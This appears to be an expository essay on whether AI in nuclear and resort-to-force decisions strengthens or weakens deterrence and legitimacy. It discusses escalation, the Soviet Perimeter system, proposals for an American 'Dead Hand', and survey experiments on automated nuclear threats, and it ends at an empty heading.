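# Whether AI in strategic decision-making stabilises or undermines deterrence and political legitimacy

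## Deterrence, crisis stability and the ways a machine can take part in a decision

Governments are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the work surrounding decisions on war, including watching for missile launches, sorting intelligence, drafting plans and, potentially, ordering retaliation. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether this makes war less likely and whether decisions made this way can be legitimate. The debate concerns a state's decision to start a war or otherwise use armed force, known as the resort-to-force decision, and the threats and escalation around it. Choosing targets on a battlefield has a separate literature. Most of the debate's vocabulary comes from the study of nuclear weapons.

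### The basic terms

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect harm or failure if it acts. A state can deter an invader by threatening punishment, such as bombing the invader's cities, or by making the invasion likely to fail, such as by mining its own beaches. Compellence uses a threat to make the other side do something or stop doing something, as when the United States demanded in 1962 that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. Scholars generally think compellence is harder than deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) give the usual reason in *Out of the Loop*, which is that a target that complies has visibly given in, while a deterred target can claim it never meant to act.

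A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes the other side will carry it out. American nuclear weapons worked, but the French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would use them to defend Paris if it meant losing New York.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Submarines at sea are the standard example, since they can still retaliate after an attacker has destroyed every silo and airfield. When both sides have this capability and each recognises that the other has it, the result is mutually assured destruction. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that peace between nuclear states arguably relied in part on this condition.

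Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear states have no incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. The incentive to race was often present during the Cold War, when Soviet leaders kept building missiles because they believed Washington was determined to stay ahead. Crisis stability, one part of strategic stability, holds when neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis, even if it fears attack.

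Simple arithmetic shows why second-strike capability matters. Suppose a government in a crisis puts the probability that the other side is about to attack at *q*. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers damage *W*. If it strikes first, it suffers damage *F* from whatever enemy forces survive. If nothing else counts, not even horror at starting a nuclear war, striking first looks better only when *F* is smaller than *q* × *W*. When most of the enemy's forces would survive, *F* is close to *W*. With *W* at 100 and *F* at 95, the government would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before striking first made sense. If a first strike could destroy most of the enemy's missiles, so that *F* fell to 30, it would only have to be more than 30% sure. The enemy can do the same calculation, and knowing this gives each side a further reason to raise its own *q*.

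### Waltz's argument, and what it leaves out

The American theorist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make their owners careful, and *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) sets out his reasoning. Leaders want their states to survive. Before a conventional war, they can convince themselves that they will win quickly, because the outcome is hard to estimate. With nuclear weapons, they need only what Waltz called "easy calculations of what one country can do to another" to see that no gain is worth the damage. Striking first does not help if the other side can still retaliate. Waltz concluded in 1988 that the probability of major war among nuclear-armed states "approaches zero".

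According to this argument, deterrence can work even if leaders do not understand each other, are not especially clever, and face a threat that is not very credible. If conquest is worth 1 and nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from attacking exceeds the gain whenever the chance of retaliation is above one in a thousand.

The main objection is that leaders misperceive and organisations make mistakes. Some of the best evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet planners that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull conducted for the Pentagon (*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). Burr and Savranskaya later published and summarised the interviews (*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, 2009).

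Part of this evidence supports Waltz's view that the damage from a nuclear war is easy to calculate. A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. In a 1972 exercise, a briefing described a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was then asked to push a button, he trembled and wanted to know whether this was definitely an exercise.

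Virtually all the Soviet interviewees had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. One reason was that satellite photographs showed American missile silos close together with little protection, so the Soviet high command inferred that the missiles were meant to be launched before they could be hit. American analysts, in turn, overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. According to the interviewees, the Soviet defence industry delivered more missiles than the armed services had asked for, and the analysts mistook the build-up for strategy. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded by that explanation. Both sides kept options for pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who seems about to strike.

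Each side had a fair idea of the damage in the sum above but a poor idea of *q*. Waltz's argument is about the damage and the objection is about *q*, so both can be right. If they are, states are cautious nearly all the time but dangerous when they believe an attack is coming.

However cautious their leaders are, military organisations must always be ready to launch nuclear weapons at a moment's notice and must never allow an accidental or unauthorised launch. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who judged it effectively impossible to meet both demands.

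Defenders of deterrence can cite the absence of any nuclear exchange, even during the war in Ukraine, and Zatsepina, though a critic, gives this record some weight. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the chance of nuclear war had been a steady 1% a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. Secrecy also hides an unknown number of close calls. In a 2014 review of the known cases, which Zatsepina cites, Patricia Lewis and colleagues concluded that the risk had been higher than people had thought.

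### Three kinds of escalation

Accidental escalation begins with an unplanned event, such as a technical fault or a human mistake. A simple example is a missile that fires because of faulty wiring.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately and the other sees the act as more threatening than intended. Alerts are an example. In a crisis, Russia can disperse its mobile missiles, send submarines out of port and load its bombers, all of which makes its forces harder to destroy. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Pavel Podvig's reference book on Russian forces, an opponent could interpret these steps as a sign of willingness to strike. The opponent may have no way to tell whether they are defensive. As Horowitz and colleagues observe, a state preparing a pre-emptive attack can look much like one preparing to respond to an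 attack it fears.

Deliberate escalation means crossing a threshold on purpose to achieve some end. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines and colleagues that American exercises in the mid-1980s had included three to five selective nuclear strikes on Soviet territory, meant to demonstrate willingness to use the weapons. He also said that Soviet forces had never planned selective strikes and would have answered any nuclear use, however limited, with full force. If both statements are accurate, an American strike intended to be limited would have started a full-scale nuclear war.

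The distinction between accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation matters for machines because the remedies differ. More testing can make accidental escalation rarer but does little against inadvertent escalation. Zatsepina stresses that a system may work exactly as its designers intended and still misread the other side's signals. A system that recommends coercive options to leaders short of time could encourage deliberate escalation without any malfunction or misreading.

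### Three degrees of machine involvement

"AI" in this debate covers two different technologies. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish older rule-based systems, which follow if-then rules written by people and have served in nuclear forces for decades, from machine learning systems, which derive their behaviour from data. But for questions of war and peace, a system's role often matters more than the technique it uses.

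Decision support is AI that informs or recommends while a human decides. It includes early-warning systems, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing ones as semi-automated systems that detect and track possible launches. The Soviet Union went further more than forty years ago. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a computer program that the KGB developed to track the balance of forces with the United States and to notify leaders when a pre-emptive nuclear strike would be required.

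Machine support can also restrict the person who uses it. Under the Soviet arrangement described in Podvig's book, the supreme commander could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order officers to generate that signal by hand. The designers probably wanted to prevent a mistaken launch, but the arrangement also stopped the supreme commander from starting a nuclear war alone.

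In automated response, a system acts by itself once conditions set in advance by humans are met. In one modest example, Russian missiles that lost their peacetime targets after the Cold War are reportedly programmed to revert to their wartime targets in the United States if they launch without a flight plan. Equipment that only transmits a human order does not reach this level of automation. The American Strategic Automated Command Control System, in service since 1968, sent messages to forces quickly, but a person had to start it.

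A machine-run system itself chooses between strategic options, within the objectives it is given. No public evidence shows that any state has built one for nuclear war. The examples that Schwartz and Horowitz mention come from films: Skynet in *The Terminator* and the war-gaming computer in *WarGames*. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is often mentioned alongside them, but it is an automated response that explodes when an attack comes and does not weigh options.

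The boundary between decision support and automated response is less firm in practice than on paper, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An officer who approves every recommendation in this way is using decision support almost as an automated response.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is the hardest real system to place on this scale. Soviet engineers devised it in the 1970s because they feared that a sudden strike on Moscow would kill everyone able to order retaliation. The rough sequence that follows is pieced together from several accounts.

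1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, described this step in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993): the General Staff sent part of the launch codes to a radio station near Moscow, which could then operate on its own.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, seismic shock and air pressure watched for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
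3. If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked its communication links to the General Staff.
4. If the links still worked, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down. If the links were dead, launch authority went straight to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, past the normal layers of command.
5. If those officers decided to fire, they launched command rockets, which flew over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes.
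6. Missiles in silos that received the signal could launch without any action by their own crews.

The timing in step 4 follows the account quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Horowitz and colleagues instead place the waiting period before the transfer of authority.

Physical evidence supports the last two steps. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Blair's sources, a radio station near Moscow had sent the launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed it in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka. The test showed that the relay worked, but not who would have triggered it in a war.

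The accounts conflict on this point. Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said in 1992 that the sensors would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button, although the system was to be on only in a crisis. Blair wrote that a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. General Andrian Danilevich told the same interviewers as Korobushin that the Soviet Union had explored an automatic trigger, found it too dangerous and stopped the work. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, which agrees in substance with Danilevich, the original plan was for the rockets to launch automatically unless someone stopped the countdown, but the planners rejected it because they might not be able to stop the countdown. Horowitz and colleagues, like Schwartz and Horowitz, also describe authority passing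 to a human officer.

Korobushin's testimony survives as an interviewer's notes, and the chapter draws on a handful of unclassified reports, one of them by Blair, so the sources are not fully independent and call for some caution. On balance, the evidence favours a system that automated everything up to the decision to fire, including who would make it and when, and then left that decision to an officer.

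The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, which seems perverse for a deterrent. Former Soviet officers explained that its purpose was to calm their own leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. The United States met the same problem with people: from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, Blair wrote, some American commanders held authority to retaliate on their own if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. (Some American writers have since proposed a Dead Hand for the United States as well.)

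### Where military use stands in 2026

Public evidence on military AI is thinner for nuclear command than for conventional war. The use of AI in intelligence analysis and planning is well documented. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for the campaign in Iran.

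The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives AI a large share of the credit for the joint American and Israeli bombing campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its security leadership. It is hard to judge from the result how much AI contributed, and helping to plan strikes is not the same as helping to decide whether to go to war.

Much less is known about the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. Scharre and Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though they named the cybersecurity of NC3 as one area where work continues. The United States is modernising its NC3 systems, and Agahi describes how AI could help process, check and present warning data, but does not claim that anyone has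 installed it.

The New Republic's article goes further and argues that the AI used in Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal, in particular to find and disable an enemy's missiles before they launch. It draws on government documents, contracting records and statements by commanders. This is a reasonable inference about future use, but the article does not document a system already in service.

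Public comments by former officials reveal little about how nuclear forces use AI now. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, was recommending a policy rather than describing current practice when he argued in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", with the launch decision left to the president. In the same conversation, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, called the way each country's military is integrating AI "obviously a well-kept secret". Outsiders know even less about Russia. Zatsepina reasons from Russian doctrine and makes no claim about what Russian nuclear forces use. The United States and China have both said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, but this leaves open how much AI may shape the warnings those humans receive.

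### Three questions that come apart

The use of AI in strategic decisions raises questions of stability, judgement and legitimacy. The first is whether machines make deterrence firmer and crises less likely to end in war. The second is whether peace can rest on optimisation, with machines working out the best response to each threat, or needs leaders who weigh things that nobody has written into the machine's objectives. The third is whether a decision for war can be legitimate when humans control less of it. Legitimacy here means the rightful standing of a decision or authority, which is different from being obeyed or effective.

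Perimeter may well have made the Cold War safer by letting Soviet leaders wait out a false alarm. But the decision to retaliate might have fallen to a government minister or, in the account that IEEE Spectrum quotes, "a 25-year-old junior officer", and Soviet citizens had no say in giving that person the power. By the time he received it, deterrence would have failed, and better sensors could not have settled whether he should kill millions more people in return. Political legitimacy does not guarantee stability either, because an automated system that a parliament debated openly and authorised by a large majority might still fire at a false alarm.

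## Whether an automated threat is more credible

De Gaulle's doubt about Paris and New York applies to almost any nuclear threat that a leader would have to carry out in person. Firing at a state that can fire back would bring retaliation far more damaging than losing most disputes, and the target knows it. If a machine would fire regardless, the doubt might disappear. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) develop this idea in *Delegating Destruction* and test it on British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs).

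### The commitment argument

The argument has five steps:

1. If the target defies a nuclear threat, carrying it out will bring retaliation and leave the threatener worse off than letting the matter drop.
2. The target knows this, so it expects a threatener who still has the choice to let the matter drop.
3. The threatener can give up the choice in advance, by setting up a system that will fire if the target crosses a stated line.
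4. The target learns of the system and believes that nobody will stop it.
5. Defiance now means nuclear war, and giving in costs less than that, so the target gives in.

The argument that an automated threat is more credible goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it happen and can still steer.

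Schelling also described a less drastic method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". Two mountain climbers share a rope, and one wants something from the other. He cannot credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. The other climber may then give in, even if he doesn't believe the first climber wants to die. Schwartz and Horowitz use this example to explain how a state might press even an aggressive demand without deciding to fight a nuclear war.

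The political scientist James Fearon wrote about a milder form of commitment, known as tying hands. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down suffers a political penalty at home, called an audience cost. The prospect of this penalty makes the leader more likely to act. The target can also infer that the leader is resolute, because an irresolute leader would have avoided the risk. A launch system that nobody can stop is a stronger commitment because it removes the leader's choice once the target has defied him, while audience costs only change his incentives.

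States have other ways to raise the risk. They can put forces on hair-trigger alert, let junior commanders fire, or try to persuade the enemy that their leader is mad. But someone must still choose to use the weapon, as the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott point out. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation removes more of that choice, because a program carries out its instructions regardless of the consequences, unless its programmers have instructed it to take them into account. They concede that humans still have to design the system, switch it on and refrain from overriding it.

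By this argument, automated threats could also lead to fewer crises. An article in War on the Rocks discusses what Schelling called a "little black box", a launch device whose response depends only on what the adversary does. The more automatic the response, the less reason the adversary has to test whether the owner will follow through, and the shorter the dangerous period should be.

### What errors do to a threat

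An automated weapon might fire if the target defies a threat, which gives the target a reason to yield, but it might also fire by error if the target yields, which weakens that reason. Suppose the target would lose 10 by yielding, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Let *p* be the probability that the weapon fires if the target defies the threat, and *f* the probability that it fires by error if the target yields. The target's expected loss is 1,000 × *p* if it defies the threat and 10 + 1,000 × *f* if it yields. It should therefore yield only if *p* exceeds *f* by more than 1 percentage point.

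If *p* is 2% and *f* is 0.5%, the target's expected loss is 15 if it complies and 20 if it defies, so it complies. If *f* is 1.5%, the expected loss from complying rises to 25, and the target does better to defy. The machine responds to defiance exactly as before, but it has become so unreliable in peace that complying no longer makes the target safe enough.

Accident risk therefore adds leverage only if yielding reduces that risk. If a faulty sensor raises *p* and *f* by the same amount, everybody is in more danger, and the target has no more reason to yield. But if the owner would switch the machine off within an hour of the target yielding, and leave it on for weeks if the target refused, the target could avoid most of the accident risk by yielding.

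A threat can be perfectly credible and still not be worth making, because the owner must also weigh the gain against the risk of accidents. Suppose the owner gains the 10 that the target gives up. With *f* at 0.5%, the expected loss from accidents is 5, so a successful threat leaves a net gain of 5. If the owner instead had a true doomsday machine, certain to fire if the target refused, the target would certainly yield. But with *f* at 1.5%, the owner would be accepting an expected loss of 15 to gain 10.

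### Retaliation after a first strike

A state might want such a machine to guarantee retaliation if an enemy strikes first, which was the purpose of Perimeter, or to help it take something from a country that has not attacked it. The commitment argument applies to both uses but is more plausible for retaliation.

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue for an American version of the Soviet Dead Hand because they worry that leaders would have too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six. Cruise missiles that are hard to detect could also destroy parts of the NC3 system before anyone knew an attack had begun. An enemy might then conclude that a quick enough strike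 would leave nobody able to order retaliation.

They consider three remedies that do not need AI:

- The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It would have to accept that many Americans would die before it responded.
- It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which Lowther and McGiffin themselves call "antithetical to American values".
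- It could place its own fast or stealthy weapons close to its adversaries, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. They think this is how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles came about, but a single power that refused to negotiate could defeat the plan.

Their fourth remedy is an AI system with responses that the president has chosen in advance. It would detect an attack, select the appropriate response and direct the forces. They distinguish this from Perimeter, which they regard as little more than a dead man's switch, because the American system would assess the incoming attack for itself.

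Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, by the same two writers in War on the Rocks, described the system in more detail. Soon after an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response. In a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary so. This is still automated response, although the machine would have some discretion in determining which scenario is closest.

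They also propose requiring several algorithms of different design to agree before a warning goes forward, with a human stepping in if the algorithms disagree. This would reduce *f*. It would also reduce *p*, because a single disagreement would interrupt the automatic response.

A reply in War on the Rocks called the original proposal "a recipe for disaster" and accused it of misjudging the threat and expecting too much of automated systems. Lowther and McGiffin had been fairly candid about the limits of such systems. They wrote that AI was "no panacea", that its failures were numerous, and that a system cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play as a program can learn the board game Go. They even said their main concern was the shrinking time available for decisions, not whether America built the system.

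The sum above suggests a more basic difficulty, which is that the United States may already have enough deterrence without automating retaliation. Suppose an enemy considering a strike today put the probability of retaliation by American submarines at 80%. If victory were worth 10 to the enemy, any probability above about 1% would be enough to deter it. Raising 80% to 99% would add no deterrence, and the machine would bring new ways to start a war by error. A Dead Hand would improve deterrence only if the enemy thought it could cut off American command from its forces almost completely, or if it wanted victory so badly that 80% was not enough.

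Lowther and McGiffin could answer that submarines do not fire without orders, and that an enemy would try to stop those orders from arriving. This is a fair point, but solving the problem does not require a machine. A president can let commanders retaliate on their own, as American presidents did during the Cold War.

Horowitz and colleagues expect states without secure nuclear forces to be the most willing to accept the risks of automation, because they have the most to lose from a first strike. For a small nuclear power facing a much stronger one, automation might raise the chance of retaliation from negligible to high enough to matter.

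Even then, how long the system stayed on would matter a great deal. With an error rate of 0.5% a year, a system that ran continuously for thirty years would have about a 14% chance of firing by mistake. Switching it on only in a crisis is much safer, but the system might then be off when a surprise attack came.

### Threats made for gain

Many scholars doubt that nuclear threats help states take things from others. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied the historical record using statistics and case studies, and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. They argue that threats to use them offensively are too hard to believe. Sceptics often cite the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation, but India did not.

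No state is known to have openly made an automated nuclear threat for gain, so there is no clear historical test of whether automation would help. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore used survey experiments. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

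In one version, respondents read that Putin himself would make the final decision. In the other, Putin had announced that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. In the automated version, they had also confirmed that the system was on.

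The respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, which measures the threat's credibility. They also reported whether they would support crossing the line, which measures the threat's effectiveness. Separately, they estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line.

Study 1 surveyed 800 British citizens in September 2023. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points. It also made people less willing to cross the line, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. Even so, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it. Automation did not produce the expected backlash. People who read about it did not see Russia as significantly more threatening, want more military spending or oppose nuclear disarmament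 more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

The wording of Study 1 probably favoured the hypothesis. Telling people that Putin "would make the final decision whether or not to use nuclear weapons" reminds them that he might decide not to. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and the matching one about the computer for Study 2, which they ran in February 2024 with about 1,060 British citizens. The effect on credibility remained. The effect on willingness to cross the line was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant.

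Study 3, in October 2024, tested the milder wording on 117 sitting MPs. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Automation made the MPs about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, but it did not make them think the threat more credible or accidents significantly more likely.

| Study | Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived chance of accidental use |
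|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | 800 citizens | about 12 points higher | lower | about 13 points higher |
| 2 (2024) | about 1,060 citizens | higher | no significant difference | higher |
| 3 (2024) | 117 MPs | no significant difference | about 9 points lower | no significant difference |

*Effect of the automated threat compared with the threat that Putin would carry out himself.*

### How well the results fit the theory

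Automation is supposed to make the target yield by making the threat more credible. Study 1 is the only one in which it significantly increased both perceived credibility and yielding. In Study 2 it significantly increased only credibility, and in Study 3 only yielding. Even in Study 1, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, perceived credibility accounted for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to cross the line, so something else must account for most of that effect.

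The questions about deliberate and accidental use correspond closely to *p* and *f* in the example. In Study 1, automation raised *p* by about 12 points and *f* by about 13, so the gap between them did not grow. If participants had been calculating expected losses, automation should not have made them more willing to yield.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might help the coercer, since brinkmanship depends on the target's sense of danger. That could be right if respondents assumed Russia would switch the system off once it had Estonia, but the question about accidents does not measure whether they did. Respondents may have found the automated scenario more frightening and backed away from it.

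The MPs' answers cast doubt on the second step of the argument, that a target will expect a human to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz report that the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% on average when Putin would decide, and at 39.1% when a machine would. The MPs already took a human threat seriously, so automation had little doubt to remove. Real governments have also taken nuclear threats seriously when no machine was involved. At one point during the war in Ukraine, American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russian lines in the south collapsed.

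Making the threat explicit affected the MPs' beliefs more than automating it did, so a leader can get much of the effect without automation. When Putin only warned NATO against using missiles or aircraft, without mentioning nuclear weapons, the MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3%. Among the public, 35% thought nuclear use more likely than not after this vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not it was automated.

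The MPs were readier to yield to the automated threat even though they did not find it more credible. One explanation Schwartz and Horowitz offer is that the MPs were less sure how credible the machine's threat was, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it, and that they preferred to avoid the worst case. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. But a potentially infinite loss would also be a reason to yield to Putin's personal threat. A dislike of unknown odds, which is common, explains the difference better.

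Their other explanation is that an unprecedented machine gives a politician a good excuse to yield. An MP who has promised to defend Estonia can tell voters that circumstances have changed. In the example, if this lowered the cost of yielding from 10 to 8, the target would yield once *p* − *f* passed 0.8% instead of 1%, even if its beliefs about the weapon stayed the same. This explanation fits the MPs' answers better than the original theory does, although the study did not test it directly.

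In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, written for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report an effect on the public's belief of more than 13 points in a sample of over 1,000. These figures do not match Study 1 and probably come from Study 2. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest", which seems about right.

### From survey answers to a crisis

Survey respondents face no consequences for being brave or cautious. These respondents also had no allies to consult, received no second message from Moscow and did not spend days arguing in cabinet. Most MPs would not make the decision in a real crisis, and the average MP is not an expert on nuclear weapons.

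Some evidence suggests that such surveys are still informative. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experiments on elites and ordinary citizens, and in over 98% of them the effects did not differ in direction. In a separate experiment, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, so public fear could weaken a government's resolve even if ministers did not share it. However, earlier studies had found fairly large gaps between elites and the public on whether to use nuclear weapons, and here the MPs and the public differed on the main measure of credibility.

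A few weeks after the MPs answered, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Russian nuclear rhetoric would not deter Britain from supporting Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz think their results cast doubt on that. But a prime minister who says this in public makes it a little harder for himself to back down, and no respondent had made such a public commitment. The experiments are reasonable evidence that an automated threat would frighten some people who would otherwise stand firm, but weak evidence about whether a government would give way.

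### Knowing that the system is on

Everyone in the experiments was also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was active. In a real crisis, the target would have to find this out, which may be the largest obstacle to making an automated threat credible. A steering wheel flying out of a car window is easy to see, but software looks the same from outside whether or not it controls the missiles.

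Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that a state would share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if a state did share the code, the target could not tell whether the same program was running in the bunker. A test launch would also leave some doubt, as the Soviet one did in 1984.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the target need not be certain that the system is on. In the example, how sure it must be depends on how likely the machine is to fire. Suppose the target thinks there is a probability *b* that the system is on, and that there is no danger if it is off. With *p* at 2% and *f* at 0.5%, the target yields only if 1.5% × *b* is more than 1%, so it must be more than two-thirds sure. If defiance would certainly make the machine fire, *b* has to be only slightly above 1%.

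The worst case is a system that is switched on when the target doesn't believe it is, because the owner has accepted all the danger and gained no leverage. This happens in *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet Union has switched on its doomsday machine but is waiting a few days to announce it.

### Overrides and bluffs

An owner would have good reason to keep a hidden off switch, since it would gain whatever leverage came from the target believing the system couldn't be stopped, and could still avoid a war that nobody wanted. But the target can work this out. Under Lowther and McGiffin's plan, a president who could switch the system to automatic could presumably switch it back, and the adversary would know it.

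The ability to switch the machine off hardly matters for retaliation, because the machine exists for the case in which nobody is left to use the switch. It matters a great deal for coercion, because the leader who made the threat can still stop the launch. In the Estonia scenario, Putin would be alive and watching when the first NATO aircraft took off, and he would have strong reason to stop a launch that would bring retaliation on Russia.

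A threat with an override can still deter, because the override might fail or come too late. Suppose a machine would certainly try to fire if the target defied the threat, and would try to fire by mistake 1.5% of the time, and that the override fails in 5% of cases. Then *p* is 5%, *f* is less than 0.1%, and the target should still yield. The doomsday machine now works like Schelling's climber at the edge, and is safer than before but still effective. But the target has to believe that the override is unreliable, while the owner has good reason to make it reliable. A target that thought the override would fail less than 1% of the time should defy.

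A government can avoid the risk of a machine's errors by only claiming to have built one. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this incentive to bluff and list several possible checks on it. Spies and intercepted messages may expose the lie. A leader caught bluffing will find it harder to convince anyone next time, and a public claim puts his reputation at stake.

They also think some leaders would be easier to believe than others. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to automate, and one who distrusts his own officers has a domestic reason to do so. Horowitz and colleagues describe the same motive in regimes that fear a coup, where automation would let a few trusted people control the nuclear forces.

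These checks might make some claims believable, but bluffing creates another problem for the coercer. If a target would yield whenever it thought a doomsday machine had slightly more than a 1% chance of being real, any nuclear state could announce one and demand something every year. A sensible government would foresee this and count the later demands among its losses from yielding now. If it expected twenty demands, each a loss of 10, it would weigh a loss of 200 against a loss of 1,000 from war, and should defy unless it thought the chance of war was above 20%. The coercer would therefore lose most of the leverage that partial belief seemed to offer.

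Schwartz and Horowitz favour an international ban on automated launch, but accept that checking compliance might be impossible. A state could not prove that it had no such system, just as it could not prove that it had one.

### If both sides commit

In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel wins only if the other driver has not done the same. Suppose each side can set up a machine that is certain to fire unless the other gives way. If only one side does so, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If neither does, nothing changes. If both do, each loses 1,000. Let *x* be the probability that the other side has already committed. Committing then yields 10 × (1 − *x*) − 1,000 × *x* on average, and holding back yields −10 × *x*. Committing is better only if *x* is less than 1%.

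A government would therefore need to be more than 99% sure that it had committed first. In a crisis it has a reason to hurry, because the first side to announce a commitment leaves the other to choose between yielding and war. Speed and secrecy make it more likely that both governments will commit, since each can switch on its system before hearing from the other.

The other side can commit itself without a machine. NATO's members have promised in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia. British soldiers would probably be among the first casualties of a Russian invasion, and the British government would then find it hard to stay out of the war. Fuhrmann and Sechser provide some evidence that such promises work. They found that a defence pact with a nuclear power makes a country less likely to become the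 target of a violent dispute. In the Estonia scenario, NATO had committed itself long before Putin announced his machine. He would be relying on the alliance to break its promise, and if it kept the promise, the machine would prevent him from backing down.

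## Whether machines improve warning and judgement in a crisis

A threat is only as safe as the warning data that set it off, whether a machine or a leader carries it out. Many people who want to keep machines out of the launch decision would therefore still use them for warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and detection, if its designers allow for the strengths and limits of both humans and machines. Peters, in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), wants the American military to use AI to understand how a crisis might escalate, but thinks reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

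These optimists are probably in a minority. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used a chatbot to search for recent publications on the subject. He found several hundred and, leaving aside the American military's own views, judged the prevailing opinion to be negative, mainly because the writers feared escalation. (A chatbot search is a crude survey.)

### What the optimists expect

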